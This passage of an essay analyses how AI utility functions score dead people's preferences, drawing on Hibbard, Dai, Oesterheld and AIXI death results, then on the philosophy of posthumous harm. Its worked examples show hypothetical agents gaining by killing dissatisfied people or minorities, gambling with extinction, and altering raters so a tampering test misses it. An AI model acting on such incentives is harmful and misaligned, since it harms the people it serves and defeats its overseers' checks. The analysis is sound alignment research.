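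But if the agent drops people from the list only after they have died, just before it works out its next action, Carol still counts when it is deciding whether to kill her. It therefore has no incentive to do it. Hibbard agrees, but objects that the agent's program would then make it shorten the list even though its own calculations wouldn't recommend doing so. The agent may try to remove that part of its program. This is Dai's time inconsistency again, and Hibbard notes that the researcher Stuart Armstrong has described a case of it under the name "motivated value selection".

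Hibbard himself scores the dead 0. Killing someone then lowers the total by whatever that person was contributing, so the people with the lowest ratings have the least protection. Killing Ann would take 0.9 from the total, while killing Carol would take only 0.3. If Carol's death allowed the agent to satisfy Ann and Ben completely, the total would be 2.0 again and the agent would be indifferent. The flattening curve would protect Carol in this case, because with square roots the average would fall from 0.80 to 0.67.

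If the agent keeps Carol's last value, her death makes no difference to the average. The agent then has no incentive either to kill her or to keep her alive, so any small benefit to Ann or Ben would decide which it does. Keeping her last value is different from freezing her preferences, because an agent that went on counting her preferences could still satisfy some of them, whereas the value stays at 0.3 whatever happens.

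If the objective assigns a dead person a value higher than her last rating, the agent has a reason to kill her, and to kill anyone else whose rating it can't raise above that value.

### Why a worst-off rule gets stuck

Hibbard also considers a score based on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which holds that economic inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least well-off. This score is the lowest rating on the list, as in the last column of the table.

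Suppose Carol dies in an accident and the agent rates her 0. The lowest rating will then be 0 whatever the agent does. It could cure Ben's arthritis or break his legs, and the score would be the same. If the agent instead keeps Carol's rating at 0.3, it has a reason to stop Ann and Ben from falling below 0.3 but no reason to do anything more for them. Ann could drop from 0.9 to 0.4 without affecting the score.

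No choice of death value avoids the problem. If the value is no higher than Carol's rating in life, her death permanently caps the score at that value. If it is higher, or if the agent drops her from the list when she dies, killing her raises the score. Since everyone on a fixed list eventually dies, a rule that scores the dead 0 will eventually leave the score stuck at 0. One living person who rates every future at 0 also keeps the score at 0.

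Hibbard also objects to the rule on political grounds, since even the most progressive societies don't help only the worst-off. For these reasons he settles on the average with the flattening curve.

### When the zero rule applies

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the agent assigns Carol a score when it finds her dead in the future being rated. Under Hibbard's rule, the agent instead scores her 0 if she is dead when she would be giving the rating, which may not be the time of the future she is rating.

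In the basic design, people alive today give the ratings, so the zero rule never applies. Carol explores a future without her and rates it herself. She might give it 0.05 because she wants to live, or 0.6 if she were very old and could see her grandchildren doing well in it. Either way, the designer no longer has to choose her death value. If she gives it 0.05 and the other ratings are unchanged, the average is 0.58. It would be lower if Ann and Ben would miss her.

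This protects Carol for much the same reason that the teacher's ranking of whole histories protects the teacher. However, Carol's model explores only a short stretch at the end of each possible history, and the agent adds up the ratings moment by moment, counting later moments slightly less. The daily scores that failed to protect the teacher were also added up by moments, but this method works better because the rater is always the living Carol, so her wish to live never lapses.

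One weakness is that a short stretch of the future may not show her how she died. The world a hundred years from now could look the same to her whether the agent killed her tonight or she died in bed at ninety. Her protection comes from the ratings of the years she would otherwise have lived.

The zero rule applies when the agent consults people as they are at some later date and the list of raters still includes someone who has died by then. Suppose Carol has died of natural causes and the agent now consults people as they are today. Her score is 0 for every possible future. Under the average, this lowers every option equally, so the agent chooses as if she were not on the list. Under the worst-off rule, it makes every option equally bad.

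Hibbard needs later raters because he doesn't want the agent to serve the same values for ever. He asks whether anyone would want the present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) still treats whether an AI should follow a person's earlier or later moral preferences as an open problem, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists generational change among the reasons a whole population's values shift. In his 2012 paper, Hibbard suggested updating the list as well, with the people on the old list deciding by consensus who counts as human. This resembles the suggestion from Dai's reader that present people should choose whose preferences will matter next.

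The book describes a more elaborate agent that learns from experience how much value its actions produce. It collects two sets of ratings for the events that followed a past action, one from people as they were just before the action and one from people as they were afterwards. If the later people rate the same events more highly, the agent may have changed the people rather than the world. Hibbard gives three versions of this test, which differ in strictness, and an action that fails it scores 0.

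The zero rule can apply here because some of the earlier raters may die before the later ratings. A death lowers the later average, but the test detects rises, so a killing on its own passes. The agent's reason not to kill has to come from the earlier ratings, made when the victim was alive and could object.

A death might hide some tampering. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol would originally have rated the results of an action at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The agent alters Ann and Ben so that they now rate the same results at 1, and Carol dies, so she is scored 0. The average is still 0.67, so the test doesn't detect the tampering. If the agent dropped Carol from the average instead, it would rise to 1 and the action would fail the test. So scoring the dead at 0, which removes the incentive to kill Carol, also seems to make this test less sensitive.

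### An agent's own death and the position of zero

Scoring the dead 0 discourages killing only because 0 is the lowest score on Hibbard's scale. The clearest analysis of why this matters is about the agent's own death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, studies AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. No real computer could run AIXI exactly.

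The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and his colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will observe and do nothing more. They prove that an agent maximising its total reward treats death exactly like entering a state where it gets a reward of 0 for ever. Nobody has to choose that value, because it follows from the sum of rewards having no more terms after death.

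This zero explains why the agent avoids certain death when rewards can't be negative and seeks it when they are all negative, provided that it knows its environment and has some option whose value isn't 0. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here, moving the range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

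*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter 2025) gives a small example in which an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 and a 50% chance of ending everything. The first step has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Always playing safe is then worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1/3. The gap between the two rewards is unchanged, but the agent now prefers the action that will soon kill it.

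The same algebra applies when the death is someone else's. If a designer adds a constant c to the score for each day a person lives, a positive c rewards keeping her alive and a negative c penalises it. The designer may never notice this, because c has no effect on decisions that don't change how long people live.

Ann, Ben and Carol's ratings add up to 2.0, or 1.7 if Carol dies and scores 0. Another designer might prefer a scale centred on zero, from −0.5 to 0.5. The same opinions then become 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 0.5, or 0.7 if Carol dies and scores 0. Her death now raises the total, although nobody's opinion has changed. If the score is an average that leaves out the dead, Carol's death raises it on both scales, so moving the zero doesn't fix that rule.

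Putting zero at the bottom also has a drawback, because nobody's life can then score lower than death, even the life of someone in constant agony who wants to die.

### What doesn't carry over from the agent to the person

An agent can keep adding to its score after a person dies, so the mathematics doesn't force the value of her death to be 0, whereas it does for the agent's own death when rewards are summed. Wyeth and Hutter show that even for the agent's own death, the zero isn't required. If a designer assigns utilities to whole histories instead of summing rewards, someone has to choose the utility of a history that ends early. They also doubt that the missing probability represents death. It may represent only ignorance, in the sense that some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions.

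An agent looking after Carol can also learn from other people's deaths, because it can observe them and find out why they happened. It can't learn from its own death in this way. Martin and colleagues prove that each time AIXI survives a danger, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, because the only evidence against this would be its own death, which it could never observe.

Negative scores can also give the agent a reason to destroy itself. If its daily reward is minus the number of her unmet wants, it can stop the losses by killing her or by destroying itself, and the latter might well be easier. Martin and his colleagues suggest that designers could use this incentive as a "tripwire" that makes an agent terminate itself once it is capable enough to be dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be a risk.

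The second way out, in which the agent destroys itself, exists only if the score is a stream of rewards that the agent receives. If its utility function covers the history of the world whether or not the agent is there to see it, the person's unmet wants still count after the agent is gone, so it gains nothing by destroying itself. A designer who switches from rewards to utilities over the world, as Hibbard does to prevent wireheading, therefore removes the way out that is harmless to her. The agent can then improve a negative score only by satisfying her wants, changing them or ending her life.

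### Agents that exist for part of a history

Hibbard starts from a list of people, but Caspar Oesterheld tries to do without one in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2018). He models the world as a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose states change at each time step according to a fixed rule. Nothing in it is labelled as a person, and a person would be a very complicated pattern of cells.

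Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely each pattern at each time step is to have each possible goal. A goal is more likely if someone pursuing it would probably have chosen that pattern, and simple goals start with a higher probability than complicated ones. The pattern's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. The agent's score adds up the welfare of every pattern at every time step.

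Each of these utility functions assigns a value to the whole history, including what happens before the pattern exists and after it has gone. So a person in effect rates all of history anew at every moment of her life. When she dies she stops giving ratings, but her earlier ratings still count, and they can be low because her life was cut short.

Suppose a woman of seventy would live another twenty years if the agent left her alone. To keep the numbers small, suppose also that she gives one rating a year, and that all her yearly selves rate the history with the long life at 0.8 and the history in which she dies tonight at 0.05. The long life scores 90 × 0.8 = 72, and dying tonight scores 70 × 0.05 = 3.5. The range from 0 to 1, which Oesterheld suggests because it avoids infinite utilities and makes people easier to compare, also helps to keep people alive.

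If the range were −1 to 0, the same ratings would be −0.2 and −0.95. The long life would score −18 and dying tonight −66.5, so the objective would still favour the woman's survival, because she has already given seventy ratings. But it would favour death for a ten-year-old with eighty years ahead of her. Her long life would also score −18, but dying tonight would score −9.5, because she has given only ten ratings.

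Strictly speaking, death removes nobody from Oesterheld's count, because the cells that made up the woman still form some pattern, first a corpse and later soil. He expects meaningless patterns to have flat utility functions, which rate every history the same, and he treats these as irrelevant to decisions. They are irrelevant when the histories being compared contain the same patterns. But when certain cells hold a living person in one history and a corpse in the other, the level of the corpse's flat function matters, because it is in effect the person's death value. If that level is 0, a living person can only add to the score, but if it is 0.5, a corpse scores more than a living person who rates the history at 0.3.

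Because the sum covers every pattern that ever exists, it also rewards an agent for filling the world with contented patterns, as Dai's U does. Oesterheld raises a similar concern, that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories. This is hard to check because the formula is impossible to compute.

### Changing, replacing or killing a person

These designs have to deal with three ways of cheating. An agent can change a person so that she gives higher ratings, add people who give higher ratings, or kill her so that she gives no more ratings. The table shows which scores each one raises.

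| Score | Changing a dissatisfied person | Adding contented people | Killing a dissatisfied person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's U, the sum over everyone who ever exists | Raises it | Raises it | Raises it if this makes room for enough contented people |
| Average of ratings given in the future, dropping the dead | Raises it | Raises it if they join the list | Raises it if she is below average |
| Average of ratings given in the future, fixed list, dead score 0 | Raises it | No effect | Lowers it, unless others gain more |
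| Average of today's ratings, fixed list | Depends on what today's people think of it | Depends on what today's people think of it | Depends on what today's people think of it |

Fixing the list stops the agent from gaining by adding people, but not by changing them. A good rule for the dead doesn't prevent tampering either, and may encourage it, because an agent that can't gain from Carol's death can still gain from altering her. Only the last score deals with all three problems, because the people who make the judgement are ones the agent hasn't yet affected. It is close to Dai's U″, with an average instead of a sum, and has the same drawback of giving one generation control over the future.

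Leaving the judgement to today's people isn't always a complete safeguard. niplav imagines someone who already prefers that the world contain as many copies of that same preference as possible. An agent that counted only existing preferences could still fill the universe with copies of it. Hibbard's average limits the effect of such a preference, since one person on a list of a million can change the score by at most a millionth.

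Changing a person's preferences isn't always cheating. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Alexandra Zinke argues that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy a preference by changing it. The person can at least still judge the change for herself, which she couldn't do if the agent had killed her.

### Would Hibbard's agent cause human extinction?

In the 2012 paper, Hibbard admits that he can't prove his agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues that it wouldn't cause human extinction. He says that "every sane human assigns nearly minimal value to human extinction", so the average value assigned to it would also be close to the minimum. Since the agent acts only to increase its score, it would not take an action that led to extinction.

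Surveys broadly support the premise. Participants in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber 2019), a study of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, thought that humanity needs to prevent its own extinction. When they ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone, most put extinction last, according to ScienceAlert. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies in the United States and China, people thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets.

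But people can rank extinction last of three outcomes without rating it near 0, and the first survey has a less reassuring result. Most people saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and losing 80 per cent of people than between losing 80 per cent and losing everyone. If one of them rates a future without a catastrophe at 0.9 and extinction at 0.05, their rating for the 80 per cent loss must be below the midpoint of 0.475, and could be 0.2. An agent using those ratings would work hard to prevent the catastrophe, but once it had happened, saving the survivors would add only 0.15.

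"Every sane human" is also too strong. The survey invitation in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* leaves open whether extinction would be good, bad or neutral, and whether it would matter if everyone chose it voluntarily. But Hibbard doesn't need unanimity, because if 1 per cent of people rated extinction at 1 and everyone else rated it at 0.02, the average would still be only about 0.03.

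The bigger gap is that a low rating for extinction stops the agent from choosing certain extinction when it has a better option, but doesn't stop it from risking extinction. Suppose the present course has an average rating of 0.67, and the agent is considering a project with a 99 per cent chance of raising this to 0.8 and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, an outcome people rate at 0.02. The project's expected score is about 0.79, so the agent goes ahead. The modelled people might be horrified by the gamble, but they rate only individual futures, and the agent then weights those ratings by probability.

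Humanity could also avoid extinction with a much smaller population. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people prefer a long future with fewer people alive at once, such as a million at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more. An agent could act on that preference without killing anyone, by ensuring that far fewer children are born.

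Hibbard's argument is even weaker for small groups. He says that the agent will avoid actions that a large majority abhor, but he acknowledges in the book that majorities can be tyrannical, noting that the Nazis came to power in a democracy. Suppose a hundred people all rate the present course at 0.6, and five of them belong to a minority that the others dislike. If the agent killed the five, the other 95 would rate the future at 0.7, and the five, judging it today, would rate it at 0. The majority gains 9.5 points and the minority loses 3, so the average rises. If the agent averages the square roots of the ratings instead, the gain is about 5.9 and the loss 3.9, so it still kills them.

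## Philosophical argument: what becomes of a preference when its holder dies

A designer who decides how a score treats a dead person's wants also takes a side in an old philosophical dispute. Suppose the teacher dies before anyone publishes her history of the town. Her wish to see it in print could lapse, leaving nothing to satisfy or frustrate; her death could frustrate it; or it could persist, so that a publisher who accepts the book next year satisfies it. Each answer has different consequences for an agent deciding whether to kill her.

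| What death does | Her wish to go on living | Her wish for publication | The argument for killing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every preference lapse | Vanishes | Vanishes | Works if the score only subtracts for unmet wants |
| Frustrates every unmet preference | Counts against the agent | Counts against the agent | Fails unless her death brings larger gains elsewhere |
| Leaves preferences in place | Stays frustrated for good | Can still come true | Fails if it relied on her wants vanishing, but may work if her death helps the agent satisfy the rest of the list |

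The answer can differ from one preference to another. One could reasonably think that death frustrates the teacher's wish to see her grandchildren grow up, leaves open her wish for the book, and cancels her wish for a softer mattress.

### Wants that give a reason to stay alive

In an essay on immortality, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that wanting something usually gives a person a reason to avoid death, since death would leave most of their desires unsatisfied. He made an exception for conditional desires, which give no reason to go on living. McMahan's example is the desire to scratch an itch, since the person would be just as content if the itch went away. Categorical desires, such as the teacher's wish to finish a second book, do give people a reason to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a woman who wants to die, but wants food and clothing for as long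 as she lives, with a father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life. The father has a reason to stay alive because he can help her.

The teacher's three unmet wants differ in whether they give her a reason to live. Her wish for her knee to stop hurting is like the itch, and doesn't give her one. Her wish for more visits from her son probably does. Her wish to have her book published is harder to classify. If she has to revise the last chapters herself, it gives her a reason to stay alive. If the agent can revise them and find a publisher without her, she may want the book published as much as ever, but she doesn't need to be alive for that to happen. McMahan says something similar about a person who wants justice in El Salvador and can do nothing to promote it. So the more capable the agent is, the fewer of the teacher's wants about the world give her a reason to live, and the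 more her protection depends on wants about her own life.

A score that only subtracts for unmet wants treats all of them as itches. This is why it favours death so easily.

People could try to make their wants more like itches by "thanatizing" them, which the Encyclopedia describes as giving up every desire that death might thwart. Instead of wanting her second book to succeed, the teacher would want it to succeed if she lives to write it. Her death would then frustrate none of her desires, but it would still prevent her from forming and satisfying new ones. And by giving up her old desires, she would already have lost much of what she stood to lose by dying. An agent that persuaded her to do this could then kill her without frustrating any of her wants, so a score that counts only frustrated wants would leave out the harm.

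### Losing a want and failing to get it

The idea that preferences lapse at death resembles an argument by the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus that death is nothing to us because we and our deaths never exist at the same time. McMahan considers a version about desires, in which death eliminates them and a desire that doesn't exist can't be frustrated. The teacher's desire to keep her desires doesn't rebut this argument, because death eliminates that desire too.

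McMahan accepts that eliminating a desire is different from frustrating it, but he denies that this makes death harmless. Eliminating a conditional desire is as good as satisfying it, because all that matters is that it isn't frustrated, but with a categorical desire, satisfaction itself matters. If the agent gave the teacher a drug that erased only her wish to write a second book, she would have one unmet want fewer, but she would still have lost something, unless she regarded the wish as a nuisance. McMahan argues that if losing the desire is bad for someone who survives the loss, it is also bad when the person ceases to exist along with it, because failing to get what one wants can be bad even for someone who is unaware of it.

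A follower of Epicurus would answer that the teacher in the drug case still exists, so there is someone the loss can harm. McMahan recognises this objection but leaves it to his other work, so his argument is strongest against people who already accept that death can harm the person who dies.

McMahan also holds that death prevents the satisfaction of a desire only if the desire would otherwise have had a reasonable chance of being satisfied. If the teacher was never going to finish a second book, dying tonight doesn't deprive her of it. A designer following McMahan would therefore have to compare her death with the life she would otherwise have had, not just check which of her desires are unmet on a particular day.

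He also doubts that desires can fully explain why death is bad. Infants have few desires that reach beyond the present moment, and perhaps none while asleep, so a theory based only on existing desires would imply that dying is bad for an infant who is awake but not for one who is asleep. Adults also come to value things they never wanted. Some people agree to have a child only to please a partner, then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything else. If they had died before becoming parents, death would have deprived them of something very good without frustrating any desire for it.

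McMahan thinks how bad a death is depends mainly on the good things the person would have had. He gives each good thing more weight if the person would have remained psychologically close to who she is now, if she already wanted it, and if she had worked towards it. In his view, the desire to go on living itself makes death only a little worse. He compares a person with children to raise and a book to finish with someone very old and ill who has little to look forward to and clings to life out of terror. He thinks death is worse for the first, though their wishes to live may be equally strong.

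This suggests that a satisfaction score can undervalue the teacher's life even if her wish to live never lapses. Her next twenty years may contain friendships and interests that she can't want yet because she doesn't know about them. A strong wish to live would still protect her from the agent, but someone with a weak wish to live and a good future would be in danger.

McMahan makes one concession to preferences that supports scoring whole histories. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he imagines a life of normal length full of strongly wanted things and a vastly longer one in which each day is only slightly better than nothing. If the second life is long enough, it contains a larger total of satisfied desires, but most people would presumably choose the first. He thinks that in such cases a person's preference between whole futures is a better guide to the value of those futures than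 the total is.

### Can anything benefit or harm the dead?

If preferences persist after death, the agent may be able to do the teacher some good after killing her. In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, Heathwood (2026) reports the impression that most people think events after death can't benefit or harm anyone. But he also describes an argument that they can, which starts from harms people never notice. Thomas Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but are so polite to his face that he never finds out. Many people think his life is worse for it. If a harm needn't affect what someone experiences, the fact that the dead experience nothing doesn't prove that they can't be harmed.

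David Boonin argues in his 2019 book *Dead Wrong* that acts after a person's death can harm that person. He begins with a woman who cheats on her partner without his ever learning of it or feeling any effect (Timmerman 2022, *David Boonin*). Boonin thinks that she harms him and that the best explanation is that she frustrates a desire of his. People also have desires about what happens after they die, and acts after their death can frustrate these too. The painter Clyfford Still spent most of his career trying to ensure that a single museum would hold his work, about 2,400 pieces in all. This happened some thirty years after he died, and Boonin thinks it was good for him.

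Still no longer existed, which raises the question of who received the benefit. George Pitcher gave the most influential answer in 1984. According to Hauskeller (2017), Pitcher held that the victim of a posthumous harm is the "ante-mortem person", the one who was once alive, not the dead one. Joel Feinberg had earlier suggested that a person's interests survive her and are what is harmed. He later gave this up because it treated each interest as a little person, and adopted a view like Pitcher's. On that view, if the teacher's heirs throw out her manuscript, they harm the woman who wanted it published, and the harm applies to the years when she wanted it.

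Heathwood argues that the heirs don't change the past, though it may sound as if they do. In Heathwood's example, a smoker announces that she has just had her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, it turns out that today's wasn't her last, but nothing has travelled back in time to alter it. In the same way, the heirs' action makes it true that the teacher had a desire that would never be fulfilled. Boonin adds that cheating on an absent partner harms them at once, although no physical cause can cross a distance instantly, so this kind of harm doesn't work like physical causation. Timmerman accepts the comparison but suspects it may be a reason to doubt the desire theory altogether.

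Whether a person can be harmed after death depends on what counts as harm. Pitcher roughly defines harm to a person as something contrary to one or more of her important desires or interests. In Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, Walter Ott grants that, under this definition, a business failing after its owner's death would harm her, but he calls the definition "false and useless". Without the word "important", it is certainly too broad. Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, it seems odd to say that Parfit's life has improved.

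Boonin therefore counts a desire only if what the person wants is relevant to her own life. The teacher's wish for her book to appear would pass this test, but her hope that a stranger on a train recovers would not. This leaves fewer desires that an agent could satisfy for her benefit after killing her. Her wish to live still counts, since hardly anything is more relevant to her life. So believing in posthumous benefits is no reason to think that the agent does her a favour by killing her. Her death frustrates some of her most important desires, and the agent would have to make up for that by satisfying others.

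### One want that keeps paying

Some desires can be satisfied or frustrated many times. In *Posthumous Repugnancy*, Kultgen (2022) imagines Rosa, who dies contented at a hundred after achieving everything she set out to do. She has one weak desire about the future, which is that whenever people speak of her after her death, they say only good things. But her neighbours think she was the Antichrist, and they start a cult that speaks ill of her every day for thousands of years. If each insult harms her slightly and the harms add up, they eventually outweigh everything good in her life. Kultgen finds this absurd and concludes that events after death can't harm anyone.

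Those who believe in posthumous harm could reply that a desire can be frustrated only once, so the first insult does all the harm. Kultgen doubts this, because each lie a friend tells seems to frustrate again the desire for one's friends to be honest.

The same arithmetic can instead reward an agent for the teacher's death. Suppose that she, like Rosa, wants people to speak kindly of her after she dies, and that each kind remark adds 0.001 points to the score. Once she is dead, the agent could arrange 10,000 kind remarks a day and earn ten points daily, as much as it would earn by satisfying ten ordinary preferences. It can't earn these points while she is alive, so if the score runs for a limited time or gives less weight to later points, the agent gains by killing her sooner. The designer can prevent this by counting each preference only once, whatever philosophers decide about Rosa.

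### The view that the desire must still exist

Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thought that a parent planning for the boy's lifetime well-being could ignore this desire, just as adults ignore their own past desires. One explanation is that an event a person wanted benefits her only if she still wants it when it happens. Heathwood calls this view concurrentism.

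Concurrentism rules out posthumous benefit and harm, at least of the kind that depends on desires. If a man wants to be cremated but his family bury him, he no longer has the desire by then. Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that an event can harm a person only if it happens while they still care about it. Mark Overvold reached a similar result by counting only desires for events that can't happen unless the person exists at the time.

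If these philosophers are right, an agent that kills the teacher and then gets her book published may please readers and make her son proud, but it does nothing for her. The agent may still be rewarded. Suppose a program stores her wants in a file and adds a point each time one comes true. The entry about the book stays in the file whether or not anyone still wants it, so the agent gets the point. A designer who accepts concurrentism has to make the program check that she is alive and still has the desire before it adds a point.

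That check also makes her wish to live lapse when she dies, so a score that only subtracts for unmet wants would again be highest at her death. Concurrentism itself doesn't imply that death is harmless, because a concurrentist can still compare whole lives, as Bradley does in the case of James Dean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 but would otherwise have prospered for another 25 years and then suffered for five. Her death is bad for her because those thirty years would have been good on the whole, even though she has no desires left to frustrate. A concurrentist can say the same about the teacher if satisfied desires add something to her life.

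### Wants that people gave up

If the desires of the dead count even though the dead no longer have them, it seems the abandoned desires of the living should count too. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, discusses Chris, who for years wanted to listen to rock music on his fiftieth birthday. His tastes begin to change a week beforehand, and by his birthday he wants easy listening instead. If frustrating any desire a person has ever had harms him, then playing Chris the music he now wants harms him.

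Boonin's solution starts by noting that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Williams draws a different distinction, about whether a desire gives someone a reason to live. Chris probably wanted rock music only if he would still want it on the day. When he changes his mind, he cancels his earlier desire, and nobody harms him by ignoring it. Desires about what happens after death generally aren't conditional in this way. As Heathwood points out, no one wants cremation only on condition that they still want it when the time comes.

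Some desires about life are unconditional too. When Parfit was young, he wanted to become a poet whether or not he would still want it as an adult. A Buddhist may want to remain one in old age even if she loses her faith. Boonin accepts that frustrating such a desire harms the person, but distinguishes making her life as a whole go worse from making the rest of it go worse. If Chris's wish for rock music was unconditional, playing easy listening adds a frustrated desire to his life as a whole but improves his life from that birthday onwards. Boonin thinks the result no longer looks strange once people see this distinction.

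Asker argues that Boonin has solved only one of two problems. Some people find the result strange because it seems to say that Chris will be worse off from now on, and Boonin can reassure them. Others think that a desire someone has given up shouldn't count, or shouldn't count in the same way as one they kept. Asker illustrates this second objection with Alex, who wants one poem read at his funeral. He first chooses Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise", then thinks it over and chooses her "On Aging" instead. Both desires are unconditional, and his family read "On Aging". If both desires count equally, the family harm him as much as they benefit him, and it made no difference which of the two poems they read. That seems wrong, because he changed his mind. Boonin's distinction doesn't help here, because Alex has no remaining life for his family to affect.

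The problem also arises with the living. Asker describes another man, Andy, who makes the same change of plan for his eightieth birthday and then has a stroke that leaves him unable to have desires about poetry. As with Alex, his family's choice of poem affects his life as a whole but not what remains of it, and they again seem to have a reason to follow his later wish.

Asker defends a principle that Steven Luper and other philosophers had already endorsed. On this principle, frustrating a desire harms someone if they won't abandon it before the time it concerns. Abandoning a desire means changing one's mind. People who lose their desires through death or a stroke haven't changed their minds, so Alex's wish for "On Aging" still counts. The principle doesn't imply that frustrating his abandoned wish for "Still I Rise" harms him. Asker compares abandoning a desire to releasing someone from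 a promise and to replacing a will with a later one.

Boonin rejects this approach as ad hoc because he sees no reason why it should matter how a desire ended. A case from Heathwood seems to support him. If Brandt's son lost his wish for the roller coaster by hitting his head, not by changing his mind, it still seems fine to ignore the wish on his fiftieth birthday. Douglas Portmore objects that the result can be arbitrary. If Alex had kept switching between the two poems, the one that counted would depend on which day he died. Portmore also thinks it strange that a desire someone held for decades and worked hard to fulfil should stop counting because of a sudden infatuation with something else.

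Asker replies that the principle states one way harm can occur and doesn't rule out others, so the decades-old desire might still count for some other reason. To deal with the switching, she suggests restricting the principle to desires that are long-standing and stable. This is enough for her purpose of showing that posthumous harm exists.

The principle isn't enough for someone writing a score, because the program has to give a number to every desire, including those the principle doesn't cover. An agent could also exploit the principle, which counts a desire the person held until death even if she would have given it up had she lived longer. Asker thinks this is defensible because only actual changes of mind affect actual well-being. But an agent that chooses when the teacher dies, as in the frozen case, also chooses which desires she still holds at death. If she is furious with her son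 this month and wants him out of her will, the agent can kill her before she forgives him and then carry out that wish. Requiring desires to be long-standing would block this case, but not one in which she was about to give up a conviction she had held for forty years.

### When the dead outnumber the living

Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, suggests that concern for the dead and for future people might guide our actions more than concern for the living, because there are so many of them. Suppose a country that counts the preferences of the dead is deciding whether to let shops open on a holy day, and it has ten dead citizens for each living one. If all the dead would have opposed the change and all the living want it, the dead outweigh the living by two to one, even if each dead person's preference has only a fifth of the weight of a living person's. Their majority also grows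 with each generation, and unlike the living, they can't be persuaded.

The dead have less influence on most decisions than this suggests, because nearly everything they wanted has already happened or failed to happen. A medieval farmer's wish for a good harvest adds the same amount to every option open to an agent today, so it can't affect the choice. The wants that still can are about things like graves, reputations, descendants and institutions.

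Boonin's restriction to desires relevant to a person's own life also removes many of these. What strangers buy on a holy day three centuries later has little to do with a dead shopkeeper's life. The restriction would help less with someone who devoted their life to keeping the day holy, since the day's future is arguably part of their life's work. A designer could also ignore wants that depend on false beliefs. If a sailor wanted to be buried at sea because he loved the sea, his family have a reason to do as he asked, but the reason is weaker if he only wanted it because he thought a sea god would then raise him from the dead. Deciding which religious or moral beliefs are false would be contentious, though, and would give whoever decided great power over what the dead are taken to want.

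When the wants of the dead and the living conflict, Boonin suggests weighing them by strength. Chan tests this with the cemeteries of Paris, which were overflowing in the late 1700s and encroaching on the property of the living. The people buried there would plausibly have objected to their bones being dug up, moved to the Catacombs and displayed to tourists, but the living clearly benefited. Chan finds Boonin's suggestion a good start but too brief to settle harder cases. Weighing by strength also doesn't solve the problem of numbers, because enough weak wishes can outweigh any finite number of strong ones.

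Another possibility is to give old wishes less weight each year. This would limit the total, but it fits badly with Pitcher's view that the harm falls on people while they were alive. How strongly someone held a wish doesn't depend on whether it is frustrated ten years later or three hundred.

Heathwood discusses a different reason for giving past desires little weight. Parfit imagined a patient who wakes in hospital unsure whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would rather have had the longer one, because it would be over. If past harms don't matter to present decisions, and posthumous harms fall on people in the past, an agent could admit that it was harming the dead and still give those harms no weight. But it isn't clear that other people should share the patient's bias towards the future, or that the bias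 makes sense for harms that nobody feels.

Concurrentism avoids the whole problem by giving the dead no weight. Heathwood notes that ignoring a will or breaking a deathbed promise may still be wrong because it violates a right or a promise, whether or not it harms anyone. This is a reply to the objection that concurrentism leaves nothing wrong with such acts. A designer could use the same idea by leaving the wants of the dead out of the score and requiring the agent to keep its promises. An agent that had promised to get the teacher's book published would still have to do so after her death, but it would earn no points for it and so would have no reason to bring about her death.

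## Philosophical argument: whether ending a preference is as good as satisfying it

An agent can deal with an unmet want by satisfying it, by removing it, or by killing the person who has it. If a score only subtracts for unmet wants, and wants end at death, all three count as equally good. Hardly anyone would accept this in the retired teacher's case. But some philosophers, for reasons unrelated to killing, hold the idea behind such a score, that satisfying a want does no more good than never having had it.

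### Antifrustrationism

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, if only preferences matter to how good a world is, a world where someone has a satisfied preference is as good as an otherwise identical world where nobody has that preference. He calls this doctrine antifrustrationism. A world where the preference is frustrated is worse than either. Fehige writes that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

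Some examples make this plausible. Suppose the teacher's front door is already blue, and the agent gives her a strong desire for a blue front door. She now has one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to see how this has benefited her.

By this standard, a satisfied preference and a missing one both score 0, and a frustrated one scores −1, so no world can score higher than an empty one. Adding a person to an empty world will almost certainly lower the total, since everyone has some frustrated preferences. By this standard alone, it would have been better if nobody had ever had preferences.

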